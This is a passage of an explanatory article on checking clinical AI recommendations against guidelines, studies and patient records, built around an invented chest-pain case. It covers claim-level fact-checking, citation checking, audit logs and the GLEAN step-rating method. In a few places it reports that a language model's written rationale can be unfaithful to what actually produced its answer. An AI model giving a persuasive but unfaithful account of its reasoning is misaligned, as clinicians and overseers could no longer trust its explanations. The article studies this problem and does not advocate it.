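# Verifying clinical AI recommendations against external sources

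## What is being verified, and against what?

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses data about a patient to advise a clinician on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Hospitals have used such software since the early 1970s, when a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain went into service in Leeds. Most of it does routine work, such as warning that two drugs on a prescription interact or that a blood test is overdue. Newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on text to write answers. They can produce a recommendation, a paragraph defending it, and a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings.

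External verification means checking one such output, or its parts, against external sources. An external source is anything outside the system that the output can be compared with, such as a guideline, a published study, the patient's record or a panel of experts. The checker may be a clinician or a program, including a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). Answer consistency, the share of repeated runs on one question that give the same answer, is not external verification because it uses no external source.

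The clinician who receives the advice usually has to check it. US law builds on that expectation. The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that some software that gives such advice escapes regulation as a medical device only if its purpose includes letting the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. How much a clinician can review depends on the kind of basis the system can give.

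### Reasons from rules, scores and language models

A rationale is the set of reasons a system gives for its recommendation. The rationale's value as evidence depends on how the system produces it.

A rule-based system stores statements of the form "if the patient takes drug A and drug B, warn the prescriber", and a separate component applies them to the patient's data. The reason for a warning is the rule and the data that triggered it. Anyone with access to the rules can trace how the data led to the warning, even when the advice is bad because the rule is out of date or the medication list is wrong.

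A risk score assigns points to each finding and adds them up, and the total places the patient in a risk group. The list of points shows exactly how the total was reached, but not why one finding carries three points and another carries one. To learn why, a reader has to go to the study in which researchers derived the weights.

A language model, by contrast, generates its rationale as text, just as it generates the recommendation. It may write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that comes before or with an answer, but this text is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes interpretable systems, which a clinician can examine directly, from opaque systems that produce a separate account of their output. That account also needs checking, and its fluency is not evidence that it is correct.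 Greengrass also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. A well-written rationale could plausibly make this bias worse.

Some products mix these methods. For example, a language model may write a paragraph that includes a score from a calculator. A checker can then trace the score but not the rest of the paragraph.

### An invented case

This invented case serves as a running example. A 62-year-old has pleuritic chest pain and a heart rate of 104 beats per minute. The Wells score is 1.5 and the D-dimer is 580 µg/L. A decision-support system based on a large language model recommends CT pulmonary angiography. Its stated reason is that the D-dimer exceeds 500 µg/L.

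Pleuritic pain is sharp chest pain that worsens when the patient breathes in or coughs. It comes from irritation of the pleura, the thin membrane around the lungs. Possible causes include pneumonia, a collapsed lung and pulmonary embolism, which the recommended scan is meant to detect. In a pulmonary embolism, a clot, usually from a deep vein in the leg, travels to the lungs and blocks an artery. A missed diagnosis can be fatal, but a false one can also harm the patient, because the usual treatment, a drug that hinders clotting, can cause serious bleeding.

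The Wells score estimates how likely an embolism is before the D-dimer test or a scan. The clinician gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 3 if every alternative diagnosis is less likely than embolism. A heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot add 1.5 points each, and coughing up blood and cancer add 1 point each. In the common two-level version, a total above 4 makes embolism "likely" and 4 or less makes it "unlikely". This patient's 1.5 points all come from the heart rate of 104, so the patient has none of the other listed features, and whoever filled in the score thought some other diagnosis at least as likely as embolism.

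D-dimer is a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. A low level makes a recent clot unlikely. A high level is much weaker evidence that there is one, because infection, surgery and cancer also raise D-dimer. The conventional cut-off is 500 µg/L. CT pulmonary angiography is a chest CT scan that uses dye injected into a vein. The dye fills the arteries of the lungs, and a clot shows up as a gap. The scan exposes the patient to radiation, and the dye occasionally causes an allergic reaction.

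### Four things to check

A checker can examine the recommendation, the facts in the rationale, the steps between those facts and the recommendation, or how the system produced its output. Each requires different evidence.

| What the checker examines | The question in the chest-pain case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Should this patient have the scan? | Guidelines on suspected embolism; an expert panel; the diagnosis that the patient turns out to have |
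| Facts in the rationale | Is the D-dimer 580 µg/L, and is 500 µg/L a recognised cut-off? | The laboratory report for the first; guidelines and studies for the second |
| Steps | Does a D-dimer above 500 µg/L justify the scan in this patient? | The conditions that a guideline attaches to the cut-off; the patient's record; expert judgement |
| Process | Did the D-dimer lead the system to recommend the scan? | Experiments on the system; for rule-based software, the log of rules that fired |

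Facts are the easiest of these to compare with a document. A claim is supported if the source states or entails it. When a system cites its sources, a checker can open each one and look for the claim. But the source may be wrong, and even a supported claim may not matter for the patient.

The reasoning steps in a rationale take more work to verify than the facts. Every fact can be well supported while the inference from them fails, because guidelines attach conditions to their thresholds. The checker therefore needs the conditions as well as the threshold, and the patient's record to see whether the patient meets those conditions.

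Guidelines and patient records do not show how a program computed a particular answer. Finding that out requires intervening on the system, for instance with an ablation test, which removes a cited finding or step and shows whether the answer changes. External sources can still help interpret the result, since a guideline may indicate which findings should have changed the answer.

### Verification and validation

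External validation is easily confused with verification against external sources, but it measures a system's accuracy on patients or sites that its developers did not use to build it. Suppose a hospital runs the chest-pain system on 1,000 of its past patients and finds the recommendation right in 920 of them. The hospital has an estimate of how often the system is right for patients like its own, but it does not know whether the recommendation for the 62-year-old is right.

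External verification checks the recommendation for the 62-year-old, and verifying that one output reveals little about the error rate over the next thousand patients. Clinicians already deal with this difference when they use the Wells score, which researchers have validated in many hospitals but a tired doctor can still add up wrongly. Greengrass points out that a generated rationale cannot by itself establish that anyone has validated the model for a case like the one at hand.

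### Plausible, faithful and sound

A plausible rationale convinces a knowledgeable reader, whereas a faithful one reports what actually led the system to its output. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat it as a matter of degree because they consider a strict pass or fail unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues call the reasoning shown in a response "expressed" clinical reasoning. A grader can score this from the text alone, but in their view, testing faithfulness requires intervening on the system.

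Sound reasoning is more demanding than either. The reasoning must have produced the output, started from true premises, used steps that hold for this patient, and covered the serious alternatives. This is a working definition. Jiang and colleagues, who note that medical educators have never agreed on what clinical reasoning is, put more weight on integrating and updating information as the patient's record grows.

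These properties do not always occur together. A rule-based alert that fires on an obsolete threshold gives a faithful reason for unsound advice. A language model can have the opposite problem. It may recommend a scan for a patient with chest pain and a raised D-dimer because many such patients in its training text went on to have one, while its rationale cites the D-dimer cut-off. That rationale would be unfaithful even if a physician found it convincing and every fact in it was true. A correct recommendation would not show that the rationale was faithful, since, as Jiang and colleagues put it, a correct final answer does not show that the supporting reasoning was sound.

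### How diagnosticians form and revise hypotheses

Part of the definition of soundness is that the system considered serious alternatives, and this is easy to overlook when checking a rationale sentence by sentence. If the system never considered an alternative, the rationale may contain no sentence about it. Hypothesis formation is where a system considers or misses alternatives, as it proposes possible diagnoses, ranks them and revises the ranking as findings arrive. *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, gives the classic description of this process, the hypothetico-deductive account.

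The account grew out of studies in the early 1970s, when groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students examine standardised patients, people who present the same complaint in the same way each time. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), the Michigan State group encouraged participants to think aloud, while the McMaster group had them review a videotape of the encounter afterwards and recall their thoughts. Both groups found that clinicians had several diagnostic hypotheses within a few minutes and then gathered data to rule them in or out.

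Early hypotheses make data gathering selective. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) explain in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that each hypothesis predicts findings that should be present if it is true, and the clinician looks for them. In the invented case, a doctor who hears about pleuritic pain and feels a fast pulse might think of embolism, pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Pneumonia would predict fever and a cough, and a collapsed lung would predict faint breath sounds on one side. To check for embolism, the doctor would examine the legs and ask about recent surgery.

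The process often goes wrong when clinicians revise their hypotheses. Elstein and Schwarz observe that in many complex problems the first set of hypotheses does not contain the correct one, so the clinician has to restructure the problem as data come in. Committing early to a favourite hypothesis makes that harder, because clinicians may forget facts that do not fit it or discount negative findings. Settling on one diagnosis while others are still open is called premature closure. Elstein and Schwarz say that nobody has established how common these errors are, and they believe expert reasoning is right in most cases.

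The early studies also found that students used the same method as experts, which was not the result the designers had hoped for. According to Norman, experts produced better hypotheses than students, but not more of them or more quickly, and the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Timing seems to have mattered less. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving*, Sprafka (1973) gave three written problems to 30 medical students and told some to form hypotheses early and others to withhold judgement until the end. The instruction made little difference.

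Success on one problem was also a poor guide to success on the next. Norman gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one case accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in performance on another. AHRQ PSNet's entry on *Medical Problem Solving* (2017), a US government page on patient safety, concludes that no generic approach to clinical problems ensures even competent performance. This suggests that when a system's rationale lists candidate diagnoses and eliminates them, that is weak evidence of quality, because good and poor diagnosticians both do this. Anyone checking the rationale has to look at which diagnoses are on the list.

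The account has limits as a description of how clinicians reason. Elstein and Schwarz think it likely that experienced physicians test hypotheses only in difficult cases and recognise patterns in familiar ones, and *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) likewise treats most diagnosis in general practice as intuitive. The evidence also rests partly on participants' reports of their own thinking, which may also be unfaithful. All of these studies are of people, so they give no reason to suppose that a language model forms hypotheses in the same way. The account is still useful for checking an output because it identifies what to look for: the initial candidates, the findings sought to separate them, and the response to findings that do not fit.

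There is a mathematical standard for revision, Bayes's theorem. The clinician starts with a pre-test probability, the probability of the disease before a new finding, and converts it to odds by dividing *p* by 1 − *p*. Then:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the frequency of a finding in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it. For example, a pre-test probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. A finding four times as common in people with the disease multiplies those odds by 4, giving odds of 1, or a post-test probability of 50%. Elstein and Schwarz stress that Bayes' theorem prescribes how to revise an opinion and does not describe what clinicians do. Probably only a minority of clinicians use it in daily practice.

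*Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* (Mandell, 2026) uses this kind of revision, without the full arithmetic, for a patient with chest pain. Leg pain and swelling, with a normal ECG and chest radiograph, raise the probability of pulmonary embolism and lower the probability of a heart attack or a collapsed lung. The likely next test is chest CT angiography. The invented patient, by contrast, has no leg signs.

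A recommendation to test needs one more step, from a probability to an action. On Mandell's account a test is worth doing only if its result will affect management. If the disease is not yet probable enough to treat, a positive result must be able to lift it above the treatment threshold, the probability at which the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm. With *B* for the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *R* for the harm of treating someone who does not, the threshold is:

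*p* = *R* / (*B* + *R*)

Mandell's example is a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. If the drug kills 1% of patients through bleeding and lowers mortality by 3 percentage points among those who really are having a heart attack, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. To assess the step from "the D-dimer exceeds 500" to "scan this patient" in the same way, a checker would need the probability of embolism given both the Wells score and the D-dimer, an estimate of how much the scan could change that probability, and the benefit and harm of the treatment that might follow.

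## Do the sources support the stated facts?

A program usually checks the facts in a rationale in four steps. It splits the rationale into single claims, retrieves passages relevant to each claim, checks whether those passages support it, and combines the results into a score. A clinician who checks by hand follows much the same steps, usually without writing them down.

### Splitting the output into claims

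A sentence often contains several claims, and one can be false while the others are true. Suppose the system in the chest-pain case writes: "The D-dimer of 580 µg/L is above the 500 µg/L cut-off, so the patient needs CT pulmonary angiography." This sentence states two facts, the patient's result and the cut-off. The word "so" adds an inference, which needs a different kind of check.

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn compared three pharmacists with two language models on this task in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. In their scenario, a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin for acne thinks she may be pregnant and asks a language model what to do. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o wrote a response, and the pharmacists split it into claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, they counted "blood tests, urine tests, and possibly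 an ultrasound" as three claims.

The pharmacists found 16 claims in the response and rated 13 of them true and three mostly true. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model for biomedicine, each found only 13 claims and rated all of them true. The share of true claims was 81% in the pharmacists' check and 100% in the models' checks. Ryan and colleagues ran the models in September 2024 and January 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

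Splitting can also remove a claim's conditions. Suppose a system states that "a D-dimer below 500 µg/L rules out embolism when the Wells score makes it unlikely." If a program shortens this to "a D-dimer below 500 µg/L rules out embolism," the judge will grade a false claim about all patients, which the system never made.

### Finding passages and reaching a verdict

The source to check depends on the claim. The checker can verify "the D-dimer is 580 µg/L" against the laboratory report, and should compare the unit as well as the number, because laboratories report D-dimer in two kinds of unit and a sample that reads 580 in one reads about half that in the other. "The patient has never had cancer" takes more work to verify because no single passage in the record establishes it. The checker has to search the whole record, which may be incomplete.

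The possible sources for medical claims run to millions of pages, so a program first has to find the few relevant passages. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, did this on a small scale, with one trial report at a time. Their program cuts the report into passages of 1,400 characters, each overlapping the next by 200 characters so that a statement running across a boundary is not lost. It then ranks the passages with BM25, a search formula that favours passages containing many of the query's words and gives extra weight to rare words. The query consists of the question and the tested model's answer and explanation.

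The five highest-ranking passages go to a judge model, GPT-5, which returns a verdict of supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It must also quote the words in the report that it based the verdict on, so a person can check the verdict without rereading the report.

"Not found" is the hardest verdict to interpret because the source may not address the point, or the search may have missed the passage that does. When Liang and colleagues gave the judge three passages instead of one, and then five, the support rate rose substantially each time. Much of the apparent lack of support with one passage therefore came from the search missing relevant text, and five passages may still have been too few for some claims.

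Measuring how closely a claim resembles its source seems to be a poor substitute for a judge, though it would take less computation. The researchers converted explanations and passages into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computed a similarity score, on which 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The median was 0.49 for supported items and 0.46 for the rest, a difference too small to separate the two groups. One likely reason is that "the drug reduced mortality" and "the drug did not reduce mortality" are nearly the same sentence.

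### Scoring support and completeness

The simplest summary of the verdicts is the share of claims that the sources support:

support rate = supported claims / all claims checked

Completeness measures something else, namely how much of what the reader needed is in the output:

completeness = required facts present / all required facts

Suppose the chest-pain system writes a longer answer with ten claims, most of them textbook statements about embolism and CT scans. The sources support nine. A panel decided beforehand that a recommendation to scan this patient should state five facts: the D-dimer, the Wells score, the patient's age, the D-dimer cut-off for that age, and whether the patient has reacted to the dye before. The answer states only the D-dimer. Its support rate is therefore 90%, but its completeness is 20%.

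A system can raise its support rate by adding trivial, easily supported claims or by leaving out difficult ones. Completeness is harder to inflate this way, but someone has to decide which facts are required, and experts may disagree.

The support rate also depends on which statements the checker counts as claims. If an answer has ten claims, of which the sources support six, contradict one and do not address three, the rate is 60%. If the checker decides that two of those three were never factual claims ("discuss this with a senior colleague") and drops them, the rate becomes 6/8, or 75%. Neither figure shows that a claim was contradicted, and that claim might be a drug dose, so it seems sensible to report contradictions separately.

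The share of claims that are supported can be much higher than the share of answers in which every claim is supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### Omission and fabrication

Claim checking is better suited to catching fabricated facts than omitted ones, because it compares the facts stated in a text with a source, and omitted facts are not in the text.

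In the isotretinoin scenario, for example, the pharmacists found no fabrication in GPT-4o's response. But early on, the response advised the woman to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, while its conclusion advised her to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop immediately, without waiting for a test or an appointment. They also thought the response understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy.

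GPT-4o's own checks missed these points. When prompted to find inconsistencies, it did not identify the conflicting advice on when to stop, which was probably the most important thing in the response. Instead, it made suggestions about more sensitive pregnancy tests, safer acne treatments, mental health support and follow-up.

A model can leave out something important before it gives any advice to check. The woman mentioned only "acne capsules" in her first message, and the researchers asked both models what further information was needed. GPT-4o's output included a request for details of the medication. OpenBioLLM-70B's output did not, and it also left out that acne medication can be a risk in pregnancy. A checker could have gone through that output sentence by sentence and found nothing wrong.

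The same models did much better on isolated statements. Ryan and colleagues wrote 20, half of them true, mostly about drugs' uses, contraindications and side effects. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19. This suggests that a model can judge single statements well and still fail to find what is missing or inconsistent in a whole response, although the study had only one scenario. The prompts gave the models no documents to check the statements against. The pharmacists looked for sources and cited them, so their checking was external verification in a fuller sense.

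Automatic checking is attractive despite these gaps because GPT-4o took 42 seconds to check one response, while the pharmacists took a mean of 18 minutes.

### Correct judgements without support

A system's answer may agree with experts even when its sources don't support the facts it gives as reasons. Liang and colleagues measured both agreement and support on the same outputs. They used 97 randomised trials from a 2023 review by Cochrane, a nonprofit that produces independent reviews of medical research. Cochrane's reviewers had used a standard tool, RoB 2, to rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted its result. The tool has questions in five areas, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how they handled missing data.

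GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions from the trial reports and briefly explained each answer. The researchers compared the answers with the reviewers' ratings, then ran the retrieve-then-verify program on the answers and explanations. OpenAI has since released newer models.

The models mostly agreed with the reviewers when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. The abstract gives the two-category accuracy as 90% to 98% across the five areas, but the results show 78% to 83% for missing data and for measurement of outcomes. Agreement was lower when the ratings had to match exactly, at 42% to 71% for GPT-5.

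Support rates were only 60% to 65%, and GPT-5 had the highest at 64.3%. GPT-5 and o3-mini matched the reviewers' two-category rating of a trial's overall risk of bias every time, yet the support rate was 37 percentage points lower than the rate of agreement with reviewers.

The gap may arise partly because a model can get many ratings right from general knowledge of how such trials usually go. For example, patients in a trial of talking therapy normally know whether they are getting it, so a model can guess that they were not blinded without finding this in the report. Some of the gap may also come from the method. BM25 matches shared words and can miss a paraphrase, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish passages the search missed from explanations that lack support. An explanation may also be based on something the report leaves out, such as how allocation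 was concealed, in which case there is no sentence to quote.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-5 as judge, it classified far more items as out of scope, and support rates fell for most topics. GPT-5 also graded its own answers in the main comparison, which raises a question about how reliable judge models are.

Still, the method alone probably doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers had GPT-5 answer again at its lowest reasoning setting, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, with no comparable change in the retrieval scores. So the measure does respond to differences in the answers. However, the study concerns ratings of trials from a single mental health review, so the 60% to 65% figure is not an estimate for advice about patients.

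### Checking a citation

Many clinical systems now attach citations to their answers, and readers seem to like them. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Physicians rated its answers as clear, relevant and well supported by citations. These ratings are evidence that the answers were plausible, but they are evidence that the sources supported the answers only to the extent that the physicians opened those sources. A reader who opens them has four separate questions to answer.

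**Does the source exist?** Language models sometimes make up references, and Liang and colleagues cite earlier research that found fabricated or inaccurate ones in systematic reviews. Searching for the title usually shows whether a source exists. Systems that retrieve documents before answering should make up fewer references, because they can cite the documents they retrieved.

A real paper may still not be relevant to the case. For example, a paper on D-dimer may cover patients recovering from surgery, whose levels are often high even without a clot. The checker has to compare the patients and the question in the paper with the case at hand.

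The blog of MDCalc, which publishes online medical calculators, describes a resident who wants to send home a 65-year-old man who briefly lost consciousness after a head injury. The resident sees no need for a CT scan because "the Canadian CT Head Rule says he's negative". The rule exists and is relevant to this kind of injury, but it counts an age of 65 or over as a high-risk feature, so it supports a scan. Someone who checked only that the rule was real and about head injuries would have missed the error.

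**Is it current and of good quality?** In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that addresses part of this question (Pennic, 2026: *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). It draws on GRADE, a framework that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use to rate evidence. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the program first checks whether a question depends on a clear claim about evidence, and excludes requests for definitions or summaries. It then grades each published paper in the answer from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance. An A indicates rigorous systematic reviews, while a D may indicate laboratory or animal research.

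GRADE normally rates the whole body of evidence on a question, so grading individual papers is an adaptation. The grade also applies to the paper, not the sentence that cites it, so a system can cite an excellent review and still misreport it.

It is not clear that tools built around the medical literature give better answers than general ones. TechTarget reports that in a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could outperform OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on several medical benchmarks. Newer versions of GPT and Claude Opus have since come out. OpenEvidence rejects the study, arguing that the benchmarks are unsuited to judging clinical decision support, that the authors have a conflict of interest, and that they neglected the possibility that the models had seen the test questions in training. Even if the results hold, the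 study compares whole products and does not isolate the effect of citing sources.

### When sources conflict or go out of date

The chest-pain recommendation can pass all the checks on its cited source and still be wrong for the patient. There are plenty of guidelines and studies behind a D-dimer cut-off of 500 µg/L. But D-dimer tends to rise with age even in people without a clot, so a fixed cut-off sends many older patients for scans they do not need. Researchers therefore developed an age-adjusted cut-off for patients over 50 in whom embolism is not already likely:

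cut-off in µg/L = age in years × 10

The age-adjusted D-dimer cutoff for a 62-year-old is 620. The patient's result of 580 is below it, and the Wells score of 1.5 puts embolism in the "unlikely" group. Under the age-adjusted rule, the D-dimer counts as negative and the patient does not need the scan.

| Claim | Source compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The D-dimer is 580 µg/L | Laboratory report | Supported |
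| 500 µg/L is a recognised cut-off | Guidelines and studies | Supported |
| The D-dimer is above the cut-off for this patient | Guideline with a fixed cut-off | Supported |
| The D-dimer is above the cut-off for this patient | Guideline with an age-adjusted cut-off | Contradicted |

The last two verdicts differ, even though the claim is the same, because a verdict always depends on the source used to check the claim. To choose between them, the checker needs the current edition of the guideline that applies where the patient is being treated. If that guideline allows either cut-off, the verdict should be that the sources conflict, and the output should have shown the clinician this conflict.

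A checker who opens only the documents the system cited may miss a conflicting rule. A new search can have the same problem if the query repeats the system's words. For example, a search for "D-dimer above 500" tends to find passages that contain 500. A neutral query, such as "D-dimer cut-off at age 62", is more likely to find contrary evidence.

Evidence can conflict, and it can also be outdated or overturned. It is outdated when a newer edition or a better estimate has replaced it, which is often clear from dates and version numbers. It is overturned when later research shows that an accepted practice does not work. This is harder to detect from the older papers because they look the same as they did before.

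Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay by the student Alex Knapp, uses an example from cardiology. For years it seemed obvious that doctors should open a narrowed coronary artery in patients with stable angina, which is predictable chest pain on exertion. The COURAGE trial challenged this view, and the ISCHEMIA trial later strengthened the challenge. But in the years just after COURAGE, a search for evidence on stable angina would still have found more papers in favour of stents than against them.

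Knapp argues that current systems are likely to fail in such periods. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from what the search returns. A standard search represents the question and each document as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

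A similarity score measures how closely a document's topic matches the question. It doesn't account for the document's publication date, the quality of the study, or whether a later trial contradicted it. If ten older papers and two newer ones match the question equally well, the answer will mostly reflect the older view.

Reversals are common enough for this to matter. The essay cites Prasad and Cifu, who found that about 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* were reversals. It also cites Javadi and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of retrieval-augmented generation dropped by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another. The systems blended the conflicting information into their answers without showing the user the contradiction. Knapp does not identify the models or questions behind the 20%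 figure, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in current products.

The essay proposes giving newer documents more weight, removing those only loosely on topic, and ranking the rest by study design, sample size and credibility. These changes would probably help, but each requires judgement. For example, if newer documents get too much weight, a small new study can displace a large, careful older one.

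A reader of the essay put its criticisms to OpenEvidence and posted the reply, which described a system that already weights evidence by quality and date and highlights disagreements. The description may be accurate, but it is unverified output from the product it describes. Confirming it would require the company's technical documents or an independent test.

### Provenance records, audit logs and CrossCover

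An investigator can repeat any of these checks later only by knowing which version of which source the system used. Alu and Oluwadare propose a design that would keep this information. It centres on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since.

In their design, every item in a curated medical library is labelled with its authors, date, type, version and a grade for the strength of its evidence. The library also flags studies that left out important groups of people, so the system can warn the clinician. When a question arrives, a terminology service translates it into standard medical concepts. This matters for abbreviations like "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. The system then retrieves documents, and a language model writes an answer in which each claim links to a source.

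An audit log records the question, the retrieved documents, the answer and the steps in between, as well as every update to the library. The log is tamper-evident, meaning nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace. An investigator could therefore establish whether, on the day of the chest-pain recommendation, the library held only a guideline with the fixed cut-off, or held both rules and the search returned only one.

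Nobody has tested this design. Alu and Oluwadare describe it as conceptual, with no prototype or experiments, and suggest simulations and studies with clinicians as next steps. Their claim that, by construction, a known source supports every assertion in the output seems too strong. A link shows which source the system attached to a claim, but that source may not support it. They list the fidelity of citations among the unsolved problems. The log has a similar limit. It can show the language model's input and output, but not how the model got from one to the other.

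*MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a separate checker between the clinician and the AI tool, which MDCalc launched in November 2026. CrossCover removes patient-identifying data from the clinician's query before the query reaches the tool. Its CrossCheck feature then compares the tool's answer with established medical evidence to catch guidance that the model has made up.

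An independent checker has an advantage over a model that reviews its own work. But Yesil cautions that the checker's value depends on the quality of its databases, that it adds a step to the clinician's work, and that it does not replace validation of the underlying model at several sites. He gives no figures for how many errors it catches or how many correct answers it wrongly flags. In the chest-pain case, nothing in the recommendation is made up. To catch the problem, CrossCheck would need the patient's age and Wells score as well as the answer, and a database that includes both the age-adjusted rule and the fixed one.

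## Does each step agree with guidelines and the patient's record?

The word "so" in the chest-pain system's rationale depends on an unstated rule that anyone with a D-dimer above 500 µg/L needs a scan. A program that checks only the stated facts does not test this rule.

To check the step, someone has to write the missing rule down and compare it with a guideline and the patient's record.

### Rule traces in expert systems

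Early expert systems made this kind of checking fairly easy. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It looked for rules that could give the answer, checked whether their conditions were met, and asked the doctor for any missing data.

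A doctor using MYCIN could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question, or "HOW" to see the rules behind a conclusion. The explanation was a trace of the rules MYCIN had applied, so checking the trace also checked the computation. An expert could compare each rule's conditions with the patient's record and the rule itself with a textbook.

But the trace did not include the reasons for the rules. For example, one rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection and few other drug options would need that reason to decide whether to break the rule.

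A checker can test whether a language model's written steps are medically correct by comparing them with guidelines and the patient's record. This comparison doesn't show whether the steps played any part in producing the answer, because they are not a log of rules the model executed.

### The chest-pain guideline as a rule

For a patient in whom a clinician suspects pulmonary embolism, the guideline with the age-adjusted cut-off comes to this:

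```
if Wells score > 4:
    scan
else:
    if age > 50:  cut-off = age × 10
    else:         cut-off = 500
    if D-dimer < cut-off:  do not scan
    else:                  scan
```

The second branch applies to the 62-year-old, so the output is "do not scan". The system's rationale differs from the rule at the line that sets the cut-off by age.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the output is only as good as the values that a person or program extracts from the record. Small changes to those values can reverse it:

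| Change to the record | What the rule computes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 1.5; cut-off 620; D-dimer below it | Do not scan |
| A later note gives the heart rate as 96 | Score 0; cut-off 620; D-dimer below it | Do not scan |
| A nurse's note describes signs of a clot in the leg | Score 4.5 | Scan |
| The clinician now thinks every alternative less likely than embolism | Score 4.5 | Scan |
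| The laboratory used the other D-dimer unit | D-dimer about 1,160 in the rule's unit; cut-off 620 | Scan |
| The correct age is 57 | Cut-off 570; D-dimer above it | Scan |

A program could find the age and the unit in structured fields, but it could miss the leg signs, which may appear only in free text. The comparison with alternative diagnoses is a judgement, and the record may reflect it only in the total score. A checker that accepts the total of 1.5 is therefore relying on the judgement of whoever filled in the form.

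The rule also applies only after someone has suspected embolism, and it gives no guidance on when to suspect it. A patient who does not need a scan under the rule could still have pneumonia or a collapsed lung. As written above, the rule does not mention patients who are pregnant or who already take a drug that hinders clotting, which can lower D-dimer. A program would still return "do not scan" for such a patient, and the output would look the same as for a patient the rule was meant for.

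### Rating each step against a guideline

Most guidelines are prose, and turning them into code takes work. GLEAN, the method in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a judge model to read the guideline and rate each of an agent's steps against it. The agent is a language model that works through a case in several steps, requesting examinations and tests before it gives a diagnosis.

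GLEAN builds on Bayes's theorem. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding logarithms, so the log-odds that the agent's diagnosis is right can be updated one step at a time:

log-odds after a step = log-odds before it + evidence from the step

The exact evidence from a step would be the logarithm of the step's likelihood ratio. Nobody can calculate this for free text, so GLEAN uses a substitute. It retrieves a guideline for the agent's final diagnosis and prompts the judge to say whether the step agrees with it. The rating *s* comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible answers:

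*s* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

GLEAN converts each rating *s* to log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and takes a weighted sum. The last step has a weight of 1, and each earlier step has half the weight of the step after it. If an agent takes three steps rated 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, their log-odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, and the weighted total is 0.35 − 0.20 + 2.20, or about 2.34.

GLEAN converts this total into a probability using a logistic regression fitted to 100 runs for which the researchers know whether the diagnosis was right. The fuller version rates each step against three guidelines and uses both the average and the lowest rating.

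When the resulting probability is too uncertain, GLEAN starts what the researchers call active verification. It retrieves another guideline for the diagnosis and also rates the steps against guidelines for two competing diagnoses. It then subtracts a fifth of the highest competing log-odds from each step's own log-odds. In the chest-pain case, sharp pain on breathing and a fast pulse fit guidelines on both embolism and pneumonia. The subtraction reduces the credit for findings like these, which do little to distinguish the two diagnoses.

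Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on past hospital patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records. The patients had one of three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, served as agents and judged their own runs. The researchers used 2,000 runs from each model, half of which ended in the right diagnosis.

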